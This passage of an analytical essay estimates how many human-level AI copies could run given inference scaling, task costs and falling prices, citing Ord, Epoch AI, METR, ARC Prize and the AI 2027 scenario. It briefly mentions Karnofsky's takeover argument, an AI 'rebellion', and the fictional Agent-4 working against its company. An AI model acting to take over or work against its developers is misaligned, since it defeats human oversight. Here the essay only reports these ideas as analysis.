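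Models that are cheaper to run give a much higher count. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents. Epoch AI had earlier shown why by estimating the output of Kimi K2.6, which has 32 billion active parameters, if it ran on the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips available at the end of 2025. For short requests, those chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch AI's posts. At 94 tokens per second of human work, that would equal 210 million people working at any moment. But the figure of 94 comes from GPT-5, and a smaller model may need more tokens for the same task or fail at it. The first human-level AI will probably be one of the most expensive models of its time to run, so the frontier-model range is more relevant.

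## How test-time reasoning lowers the count

A developer can make an AI system more capable by using more computation to train it or by letting it reason longer on each task. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Toby Ord compares these to giving employees more years of training or more time for each job. An employer pays for the training once but pays for the extra time on every job. The difference is larger for an AI developer, because the cluster built for a big training run can later run copies of the system, while longer reasoning takes up chips that could otherwise run more copies.

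### Fewer copies or slower ones

In a February 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord considered how copy counts would change if most further progress came from reasoning at deployment, after training. OpenAI had recently announced o1, which improves its answers by writing long chains of thought. Press reports suggested that developers were getting only modest gains from more pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If reasoning at deployment takes 100 times more inference per task, chips that could have handled a million tasks at once can handle 10,000.

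In a footnote to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (revised version, Centre for the Governance of AI), Ord (2025) says one could also think of the systems as 100 times slower. Amodei's instances work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so this would slow them to 0.1 to 1 times human speed. Whether the copies are fewer or slower, the chips do a hundredth as much work per day.

How the model spends the extra tokens determines which description fits. If it spends them all on longer chains of thought, the hypothetical fleet from the general formula still has 2 million copies, but each does a twentieth of one person's work instead of five people's. If the system instead makes 100 parallel attempts at each task and keeps the best, it can work on only 20,000 tasks at once, each at five times human speed. Both fleets do the work of 100,000 people, but the second would finish an urgent project much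 sooner.

Long chains of reasoning may reduce the number of copies by more than a factor of 100. Ord gives 1,000 tokens as a typical answer for a model of GPT-4's generation, so 100 times as much reasoning means 100,000 tokens. If the model keeps all of them in its working memory, each copy needs far more space and bandwidth, as in the long-context examples. Parallel attempts with short contexts avoid most of this increase.

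### Two routes to the same ability

In the February essay, Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of spending. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training compute + 0.7 × orders of inference compute

The 0.7 is near the middle of the range in the research he cites, where ten times more inference often helped as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training.

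The arithmetic below uses the rule to calculate a number of copies, which Ord doesn't do. It assumes that a developer splits extra training compute between parameters and data as the Chinchilla rule recommends, and that training runs of any size take equally long. Suppose a developer's training cluster could do the work of 1 million people if its current model were at human level, but that level is two orders of magnitude away.

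If the developer closes the gap by pre-training, it needs a cluster 100 times as large. The new model has 10 times as many parameters, so each token costs 10 times as much:

1 million × 100 ÷ 10 = 10 million workers

If it closes the gap by reasoning, the cluster and the model stay the same, but each task needs 2 ÷ 0.7 = 2.86 orders of magnitude more inference, or about 720 times as much:

1 million ÷ 720 = about 1,400 workers

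The middle row of this table splits the gain equally between the two.

| Route | Training cluster | Cost per token | Tokens per task | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | × 100 | × 10 | × 1 | 10 million |
| One order from each | × 10 | × 3.2 | × 27 | 120,000 |
| Reasoning only | × 1 | × 1 | × 720 | 1,400 |

Finnveden's observation that a more expensive training run leaves room for more copies is right for the first row, but reasoning reverses it.

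The 7,200-fold gap between the top and bottom rows is partly a difference in chips. A company that runs copies on its whole fleet may own just as many chips after a small training run as after a large one. If the developer in the bottom row also had 100 times as many chips, it could run 140,000 workers, and the gap would shrink to a factor of 72. The bottom row also depends on the exchange rate between inference and pre-training. It rises to 10,000 workers if ten times more inference is worth ten times more pre-training, and falls to 100 if it is worth only about three times more.

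The top row may not be available, since it requires ten times as much training data. Ord suspects that larger models disappointed because good text was scarce. The web holds about 30 times as much unused text as developers used to pre-train a model at GPT-4's level, but much of it may be too low in quality to help.

By October, Ord had dropped the formula. He gave the range of 3 to 10 directly and added that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. He also changed the assumed level of the pre-trained model from GPT-4 to GPT-5. He kept one example that fits the old formula, in which 10,000 times more inference raises a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to the level of one trained with 10²⁷.

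In February, Ord wrote that the reasoning model could take on 1% as many tasks as if pre-training had provided the improvement. In October, he kept the factor of 100 but made the comparison clearer, setting the model against "an equally powerful pre-trained model" on the same number of chips. But by his own rule, a hundredfold increase in inference is equivalent to 1.4 orders of magnitude of pre-training, and a model with that much more pre-training would have five times as many parameters. The reasoning model could therefore take on 5% as many tasks on the same chips, or 0.2% as many if each model ran on its own training cluster. The 1% is exact only in comparison with the original model without the extra reasoning, and that model isn't good enough to do the work.

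### When the system costs more than a person

The reasoning multiplier that lowers the count also raises the price of each hour of work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord supposes that a transformative system needs 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. An hour of human-level work might then cost $1 if pre-training supplied all of that increase, but $10,000 if reasoning supplied it.

He gets there by assuming that the cost per use rises tenfold for every tenfold increase in pre-training that reasoning replaces. His rule of thumb implies a slightly smaller multiplier of about 8.5, because replacing a tenfold increase in pre-training takes 27 times more inference, but the bigger pre-trained model would itself have cost 3.2 times as much to run (27 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 8.5). Over four orders of magnitude, the rule turns $1 into about $5,200, so his round number is high by only a factor of two.

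At $10,000 an hour, $1 billion buys 100,000 hours of work, about what 50 full-time employees do in a year. At $1 an hour, the same money buys the work of 500,000 employees. The system would stop being worth using well before its cost reached $10,000 an hour. If it would cost $1 an hour without extra reasoning and a person doing the same job earns $50, the system is cheaper only while reasoning multiplies its cost by less than 50.

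Even a system far too expensive for ordinary work would have some uses. Ord suggests that at $1 million an hour, a six-hour demonstration to the United Nations General Assembly could be worth the $6 million. Safety researchers could also study such a system before it was cheap enough to change the economy. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that the world might not have enough computing power to run as many copies as a rebellion would need. That would be a serious problem for Karnofsky's argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, at least in the early years, because it relies on hundreds of millions of copies.

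Ord doesn't expect the price to stay that high. He imagines it halving every few months, with new groups of customers joining each time. The number of workers would then rise gradually after the system is finished instead of starting at its peak. But he warns that the price could stop falling while the system is still too expensive for almost all tasks.

Developers also have a financial reason to keep the multiplier low. Once a company spends most of its compute on serving customers, ten times more pre-training raises its total compute only about threefold, because the larger model takes more compute to run, while ten times more reasoning on every task raises it almost tenfold. A company with many customers should therefore prefer pre-training for as long as pre-training works.

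### Moving the reasoning into training

Ord's low count is based on the assumption that the developer spends compute on the reasoning again for every task. The developer could instead use the reasoning during training, so that later copies need less of it.

AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, shows how this can work. It started with a neural network that estimated which moves were promising and who would win from a given board position. In practice games, a search procedure used the network thousands of times to look ahead, which made the program a much stronger player. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search directly, a step called distillation, and repeated the cycle with the improved network. Ord calculates that the cycle ran about 1,160 times over 40 days, with 25,000 games in each round.

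With search, the final version of AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s. Without search it reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. Because the network alone doesn't need thousands of evaluations for each move, the same chips can play thousands of times as many games. But removing search lowered its rating by more than 2,000 points, so distilling the search into the network preserved only part of the ability.

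For a language model, the developer would use distillation, training a new model to give the slow reasoner's final answers without the hidden steps. With the example multiplier of 720, the count would return from 1,400 workers to 1 million if this fully succeeded. If it removed nine tenths of the extra tokens, the count would be 14,000. The developer could also have the slow reasoner write and check new training data for a larger model, which would make the pre-training route available again.

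Ord was already unsure about this in February, when he noted that the process might level off early or require a larger model in each round. A larger model would offset part of the saving. By October he was more doubtful, because he had not seen any laboratory use repeated distillation successfully on language models. He also mentions that xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4, yet the model didn't seem to improve much. He calls this evidence inconclusive.

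Even if distillation works well, it may come too late to raise the count on the first day. The slow reasoner must exist before anyone can distil it, so a developer will probably reach human level with the slow version first. AlphaGo Zero's rounds averaged about 50 minutes each, but a round for a frontier language model could take much longer. Until that round finishes, the developer can run only the lower number of copies.

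### Using more reasoning only where it helps

An operator can choose how much reasoning to use on each task. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematics problem and the normal amount on a problem that needs only intuition. A bigger model, by contrast, uses more compute on every task.

Suppose 1% of a workforce's hours go to problems that need 1,000 times the normal reasoning, and the other 99% need none of the extra. The average multiplier is:

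0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = about 11

A fleet that could do the work of 10 million people without extra reasoning can do the work of about 910,000 if 1% of the hours are hard enough to need it. Those hours take up 91% of the fleet's computation. If 10% of the hours were that hard, the average hour would take about 101 times as much computation as one without extra reasoning, and the fleet could do the work of only 99,000 people.

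A developer can also use enormous amounts of compute on a few chosen problems. Ord points out that a single question could use trillions of tokens before it noticeably affected the company's total compute, while doubling the reasoning on every question could have a noticeable effect. With a multiplier of 100,000, the fleet in the example could still do the work of 100 people. That could be valuable inside an AI laboratory long before the system was cheap enough to sell.

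But extra reasoning has limits. It helps most on problems where the system can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. Ord says many methods reach a plateau that more computation can't get past. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said models lose coherence each time the chain of thought gets ten times longer, unless the developer uses a lot of reinforcement learning to prevent it. However, plateaus have moved quickly. OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

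A plateau in the gains from reasoning can make the eventual count higher. Suppose human level is four orders of magnitude away and reasoning stops helping beyond a multiplier of 1,000. By the 0.7 rule, reasoning can supply only 2.1 of the four orders, so the other 1.9 must come from pre-training. That larger run leaves room for about nine times as many copies, so the count falls by a factor of 1,000 ÷ 9, or about 110. If reasoning could close the whole gap, the developer would reach human level without the larger run, but the count would fall by a factor of about 520,000. The plateau therefore delays the first human-level AI but allows thousands of times as many copies to run when it arrives.

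### Counting the same reasoning twice

Ord's factor should apply only to counts that leave reasoning out. In the appendix to his essay, more reasoning means more tokens per answer, and token-based estimates of human-equivalent workers already account for token use. Epoch AI bases its estimate on GPT-5's measured token use, which includes reasoning. Dividing the resulting 7 million workers by 100 to allow for reasoning would count much of the same reasoning twice.

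Test-time reasoning lowers the count by a factor equal to the new number of tokens per hour of human work divided by the number already in the estimate. If the first human-level AI needs 3.4 million tokens for an hour of human work, ten times the 340,000 implied by Epoch AI's median, the estimate of 7 million falls to 700,000. The count based on thinking pace uses only 30,000 tokens an hour, so it falls by a factor of 113, from 80 million workers to about 700,000. The two estimates agree because each now includes the same reasoning once. Dividing the 7 million by 113 would count some of the reasoning twice and give 62,000, which is too low by a factor of 11.

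Counts of streams from a training cluster usually need the full adjustment for test-time reasoning. In the 15-trillion-token example, each of the 650,000 streams generates 8 tokens a second, about the pace of human thought. If they used as many tokens per task as GPT-5, they would do the work of about 55,000 people. With ten times as much reasoning, they would do the work of about 5,500.

### Large amounts of mediocre thinking

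Well before o1, Finnveden expected early human-level work to come from huge numbers of individually unimpressive tokens. He estimated that a quarter of the world's chips in 2023 could produce at least 23 million tokens a second, and pointed out that this was far more than the number of AI researchers in the world. If one token were worth one second of a researcher's thinking, AI would already do much more research than people. So when AI first overtakes human researchers, the average token should be worth much less than a second of human thought.

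Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories have around 10,000 staff. With 23 million tokens a second, a system matching all of them at once could use 2,300 tokens for each second of one person's work. That is about 25 times Epoch AI's median, so the system could match them even if it were very inefficient.

Finnveden expected the quality to come from three sources. A single copy could think through many more explicit steps than a skilled person would need, or it could split a problem into small parts for other copies. The system could also generate a huge number of solutions and evaluate them all before choosing one. A user might see none of this and think they were dealing with one very clever AI.

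It is hard to say how many copies such a system has. If Finnveden's 500,000 streams together do the work of 10,000 researchers, each stream does a fiftieth of one person's job, and most of them may be producing drafts that the system throws away. Calling them "half a million copies of a human-level AI" would be very misleading, since no single stream is at human level. The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* recommends measuring throughput in FLOP instead of comparing AI and human thinking speeds. That avoids having to define a copy, but it doesn't measure how much useful work the computation does.

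A reviewer later commented under Finnveden's post that it missed how extra inference can make a model think better, as it did for o1, instead of only letting it do more work in parallel. The reviewer concedes that many systems still make several complete attempts and keep the best, which is fairly close to what Finnveden described. Finnveden replied that some kinds of long reasoning would still count as a lot of mediocre thinking. The disagreement matters more for safety than for the count, because Finnveden had hoped that people could easily check a system whose steps were all simple.

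Finnveden's prediction assumes, as he says in a footnote, that numbers or speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. If they can, AI labour will overtake human labour while matching one worker still takes an enormous number of tokens, and the first count will be low. Otherwise, people will do most of the research until a model is good enough, and AI will then overtake them by a huge margin. If matching each researcher takes 94 tokens a second, as Epoch AI's median implies, the same 23 million tokens a second would do the work of about 245,000 researchers, almost 25 times the staff of the leading laboratories. Finnveden also says AI might take over one kind of task at a time, without many weak copies ever combining to replace a whole person.

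## What test-time reasoning costs per task in current systems

Developers charge for the tokens a model spends on reasoning, even when the user never sees them, so the price of a finished task reflects how much reasoning it took. Prices also make it possible to count workers without any figures for chips or tokens:

human-equivalent workers = yearly budget ÷ (cost of one human-equivalent hour × hours worked per year)

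A human-equivalent hour is the amount of machine work needed to do what a person does in an hour. Suppose a developer spends $50 billion a year on running copies, which is nearly three times Anthropic's total compute spending at its early 2026 rate. If a human-equivalent hour costs $100 and a full-time job takes 2,000 hours a year, the equivalent of one full-time worker costs $200,000 a year, and the budget pays for 250,000 workers. At $1 an hour, it pays for 25 million. In general, the number of workers is 25 million divided by the hourly cost in dollars.

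To find the hourly cost, you need to know how much the system cost to run, how often it succeeded and how long a person would have taken. Few tests of 2026 systems record all three.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Failed attempts can cost much more than successful ones. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and importance. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check it.

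Epoch AI ran five models, and only GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, solved any problems. It solved two, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. But its full run cost about $20,000, nearly all of it spent on failed attempts, which comes to about $10,000 per solution.

Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems for a total of more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 per problem solved.

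| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The cheapest successful attempts at each of the five problems cost $1,586 in total, less than 1% of what Epoch AI spent. Epoch AI spent the rest on repeat attempts and on problems Astra never solved. An operator who could tell in advance which problems a model can solve would pay far less.

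Epoch AI gives no human cost, and nobody knows how long a person would have taken to solve these problems. At $100 an hour, $44,000 would pay a mathematician for 11 weeks. That may well be too short, because Bloom chose only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. If each of the five would have taken a mathematician a year, Astra cost $22 per human-equivalent hour. Requiring Lean also makes the machine look more expensive than it has to be. When an OpenAI model solved a different Erdős problem, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

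Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from an OpenAI release that month, but AI companies disclose little about how much computing their mathematical results take.

### Games, where more reasoning lowered the bill

Longer reasoning doesn't always make a task more expensive. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on puzzles, runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player must work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. The scores and costs below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and are for a run through the whole set of games.

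| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Software that keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard software, Astra cost about half as much at its maximum reasoning setting as with no reasoning, and it scored far higher. It probably made fewer wasted moves when it reasoned more about each one, and every move uses tokens. The reasoning multiplier can therefore be well above 1 for a single answer but below 1 for the whole job.

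The software made an even bigger difference. The standard version carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write, while the other keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. On games it solved with both versions, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the second.

People were still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid testers $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or about $17.78 per completed game. At that rate, the $18,817 spent on Astra's run would have paid people to complete about 1,060 games. The set Astra played must be far smaller, because ARC Prize counts only 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both kinds of software, even with the public games included. If the set had 100 games (an invented number), Astra would have cost $188 per game. A person needs about ten minutes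 per game, so that is about $1,130 per human-equivalent hour, more than ten times what the testers earned.

The most famous example of expensive reasoning is from December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles from ARC Prize's original benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists 33.5 million tokens and $2,680 for that run. The token count is a total for all 100 puzzles, since the table lists it beside the cost of the whole set and has a separate column for cost per task, though at least one forum comment gives it as a per-task figure. Each puzzle therefore used about 335,000 tokens and cost about $27, spread over six attempts. A second run used 172 times as much computation, which implies about 5.8 billion tokens. The 5.7 billion often quoted for that run must therefore also be a total, or roughly 57 million tokens per puzzle.

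### Research, where experiments can cost more than reasoning

METR (2026) compared people and AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two regular contributors and estimates that a person needs about 16 hours to speed up the training by another 1%, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then ran AI agents on the same task six times, at about $10,000 per run.

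GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. A gain of 1.5% equals 24 hours of human work, so Opus 4.8 cost about $417 per hour of equivalent human work.

The cost rises steeply during the run, which that average doesn't show. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which a person and the agent would achieve the same improvement. Its estimates for these agents run from zero to about $3,300. An agent is cheaper than a person below its horizon and costs the same $150 an hour at the horizon. Beyond that, more spending brings little further improvement. METR suggests that running the agent again doesn't help much, because it can find only certain kinds of improvement and a second run would look for the same ones. Many copies working at once could run out of suitable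 work in the same way, and a count of copies based on the price of the first few hours would then be far too high.

Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most of METR's runs, so reasoning and other token use by Opus 4.8 cost only about $42 to $125 per human-equivalent hour. The comparison makes the agents look somewhat too expensive relative to humans, because METR thinks its setup led to wasted experiments and its human figure covers only wages.

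*RSI Arena* (2026), a later test in which ten agents each trained a language model, had a similar balance of costs. Each agent had a token budget, of which Astra used $288, and 1,000 hours of GPU (AI chip) time, which would cost $2,500 at $2.50 per hour. Agents that used more GPU time didn't produce better models. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 hours, and people rated its model above those of two agents that had used about 1,000 each.

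METR tested no model newer than Opus 4.8, and its result already looks dated. *TasteVal* (2026) compares agents with human experts on experimental research and counts both tokens and GPU time. On four of its tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed the experts and cost less, with expert time priced at $119 an hour. The experts never became more cost-effective within the budgets tested, so no expenditure horizon could be measured. METR had written that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research. Four tasks are far from that, and the experts' own results varied widely. Still, an estimate based on early-2026 models would already be too pessimistic for this kind of work.

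### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

The most direct estimates of hourly cost are for 2025 models. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) uses a METR chart that plots spending on tokens against a model's time horizon, the length of software task it completes with a 50% success rate. Ord divided the cost of a task by the time a person would need for it.

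Each model's cost per hour of human work is lowest at a particular task length. At that length, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 cost about $0.40 an hour and o3 about $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. The hourly cost rises quickly on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the cost per task rose from about $10 to $240 for a task less than three times as long. o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of about an hour and a half, the limit of its ability.

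Ord also found that models able to do longer tasks tended to cost more per hour, even at their cheapest point. He considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, METR's time horizons would show what models can do well before it is affordable. He cautions that the chart covers only a few models, and that METR may have estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from an older model's price, which could make the estimates several times too high.

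Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out, and that a given ability gets cheaper afterwards. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that, in general, a given ability gets very roughly 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. If the faster rate holds, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

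Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so the user pays for each gain again on every task. He estimates from OpenAI's charts for o1 that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI agrees that the gains come largely with longer outputs, but it gives little weight to the 10,000 figure, which Ord read off a few points on charts without numbers on one axis. Better training methods since o1 have probably reduced the reinforcement learning compute needed for the same benefit.

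*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching any fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The first human-level AI will by definition set a record, so its initial cost will follow the rising trend. From then on, the cost of matching its performance will follow the falling trend.

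### How fast the price of a fixed ability falls

Gundlach and colleagues combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks. Their main estimates leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | Range |
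|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The software estimate is the most relevant to a remote worker but also the weakest, because it uses only 13 data points and its range includes the possibility that costs rose. How fast costs fell also depended heavily on the level of ability. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate large ones do better on tests than on unfamiliar work.

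In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower decline in what sellers charge per token. For models of a given ability, the price fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, though other reasonable treatments of the data give 29% to 59%. The estimate combines 21,024 posted prices with a scale of model ability built from 4,605 benchmark scores. Half of the total drop came in two months, when companies released cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano, and there was no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026.

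Some of the gap comes from different definitions, since Zhu averages over the whole market while Gundlach and colleagues mainly track the models that offer the best value. Price per token also leaves out any saving from using fewer tokens, which was the entire saving in Epoch AI's FrontierMath example. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task as well, but couldn't tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen, and withdrew a result from an earlier version. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so the series couldn't reflect models using fewer tokens over time.

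Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate of a 13-fold fall each year, too few to test the estimate. In one comparison, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Artificial Analysis found that Astra matches Claude Fable 5 on an index of coding tasks at less than half the cost per task.

### How long a first-day count stays accurate

On a fixed budget, halving the hourly cost doubles the number of workers. The table starts from the 250,000 workers that $50 billion buys at $100 an hour.

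| Rate of decline | Time for the count to double | Workers after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | 3 months | 3.3 million |
| 10-fold a year | 4 months | 2.5 million |
| 5-fold a year | 5 months | 1.25 million |
| 3-fold a year, from better algorithms alone | 8 months | 750,000 |
| 40% a year, per token | 16 months | 420,000 |

The threefold row is the best guide for a developer with a fixed set of chips. Gundlach and colleagues get that rate by using only openly available models, whose sellers can charge little markup, and then removing the effect of cheaper hardware. A price cut from competition or new chips lets a customer buy more work, but it doesn't let the developer run more copies on its existing chips.

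At most of these rates, the number of copies that could run on the first day would double within eight months, even if the developer added no chips. The increase would probably come in jumps, as the change did in Zhu's data, when the developer releases a cheaper version. This assumes that the developer keeps running a model of the same ability. If it spends the savings on a smarter model, as 01.me expects, the number of copies may hardly rise.

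### Where measured systems fall on the $50 billion scale

The next table converts each hourly cost into a number of workers. Two of its rows depend on the earlier assumptions about the mathematicians' time and the number of games.

| System and work | Cost per human-equivalent hour | Workers for $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.5, software tasks of the cheapest length | $0.40 | 62.5 million |
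| GPT-5, 45-minute software tasks | $13 | 1.9 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, Erdős problems, if each takes a person a year | $22 | 1.1 million |
| o3, software tasks of the cheapest length | $40 | 625,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, four research tasks | under about $119 | over about 210,000 |
| GPT-5, two-hour software tasks | $120 | 208,000 |
| o3, 90-minute software tasks | $350 | 71,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, NanoGPT, over a $10,000 run | $417 | 60,000 |
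| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, if the set has 100 games | $1,130 | 22,000 |

The counts in the five rows for software tasks should be lower still, because those models fail half the time. If a test can catch the failures, the counts fall by half.

These are mostly prices charged to customers, while a developer running its own model pays only for the chips. In early 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. At that ratio, work listed at $100 an hour would cost the developer about $15, and $50 billion would buy 1.7 million workers instead of 250,000.

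At the cheap end, a single buyer spending $50 billion would surely drive up the price, though the count assumes otherwise. The 62.5 million workers in the top row would work 125 billion hours a year, equal to 14 million people working around the clock. That one buyer would need between a sixth and four fifths of the work that all the agents in Li and Bye's worldwide estimate could do.

The comparison with wages works best for short software tasks with clear instructions and an automatic test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its human times are closer to those of a new hire or contractor than to those of an employee who already knows the project. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and agents do worse on such work. An employer who could divide a two-hour job into independent 45-minute pieces would pay about $13 an hour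 for GPT-5 instead of $120, but somebody who understands the whole job would have to divide it and combine the results.

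## The copy counts assumed in scenario forecasts

AI 2027, published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the story's authors, explain in its notes that it shows roughly the course of events they considered most likely, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The story gives the number of copies at several points. The arithmetic behind those numbers is in Romeo Dean's compute forecast, which is also the source of the one-chip calculation.

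### The copies in the story

AI 2027 gives no exact copy count for its early models. Agent-2, which helps with research in early 2027, runs in "thousands of copies". In March 2027 OpenBrain finishes Agent-3, which can do any coding task better than the best human engineer but is weaker at deciding what to research. The company runs 200,000 copies of it at 30 times human thinking speed. By June there are 250,000. In September OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, and even at human speed a single copy would be better at AI research than any person. In the ending where OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against the company, the same 300,000 copies run at 60 times human speed.

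The compute forecast starts from the leading company's computing power. AI 2027 gives it an average of 7 million H100e in the first quarter of 2027, of which 6% runs AI researchers:

7 million × 0.06 = 420,000 H100e

Dean rounds this to 400,000 and assumes it consists of 4,000 chips of the company's own design. He then chooses a balance between the number of copies and their speed. The story uses different balances for the same months, so total output is the best comparison. A chart in the story sets human thinking speed at 10 words, or about 13 tokens, a second.

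| Period in 2027 | Story | Tokens per second, total | Compute forecast | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 200,000 at 30× | 80 million | 300,000 at 230 tokens per second | 69 million |
| April–June | 250,000, speed not given | – | 400,000 at 290 | 116 million |
| July–September | 300,000 at 50× | 200 million | 500,000 at 360 | 180 million |
| October–December | 300,000 at 60× | 240 million | 600,000 at 430 | 258 million |

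The story has fewer copies than the forecast because its copies are faster. Where both give a speed, the number of copies multiplied by their speed differs by less than 20%.

The summary of the compute forecast doesn't fit this pattern. It gives about 1 million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, still using 6% of the company's compute. That would be 667 million tokens a second, 2.6 times the forecast's total for the fourth quarter. Dean gives no reason for the difference. The summary describes the end of the year and the table gives a three-month average, but total output rises by only 43% from the third quarter to the fourth, so another 2.6-fold rise within weeks would be abrupt. The summary probably comes from a different draft. The chips wouldn't rule out its figure, because by then the average model has shrunk from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion and each token takes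 a fifth as much compute.

The early-2027 figure is harder to reconcile with the chips' capacity. At 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per token, 69 million tokens a second takes 1.38 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 86% of the peak speed of 4,000 of Dean's chips with 4-bit numbers. Dean assumes OpenAI reached 10% of peak when serving customers in 2024. A chip built for running models, with plenty of similar work to batch together, should reach a much higher share, but 86% is more than Erdil thinks chips can sustain. At 30%, the top of Epoch AI's range, the same chips would run about 104,000 copies at 230 tokens a second each.

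### Why only 6%

OpenBrain could run far more copies than it does. If all 7 million H100e ran Agent-3 as efficiently as Dean's chips, there would be 5 million copies in early 2027. AI 2027 keeps the share of compute used to run copies at 6% because research labour is abundant by then and experiments are short of compute, the problem Inference Magazine described.

| Use of the leading company's compute | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
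|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The famous counts in the story therefore leave out every copy that works for a customer. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much to run as Agent-3 and is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Serving customers takes 18% of 12 million H100e that quarter, or about 2.2 million. Suppose those chips ran Agent-3-mini as efficiently as the in-house chips ran Agent-3:

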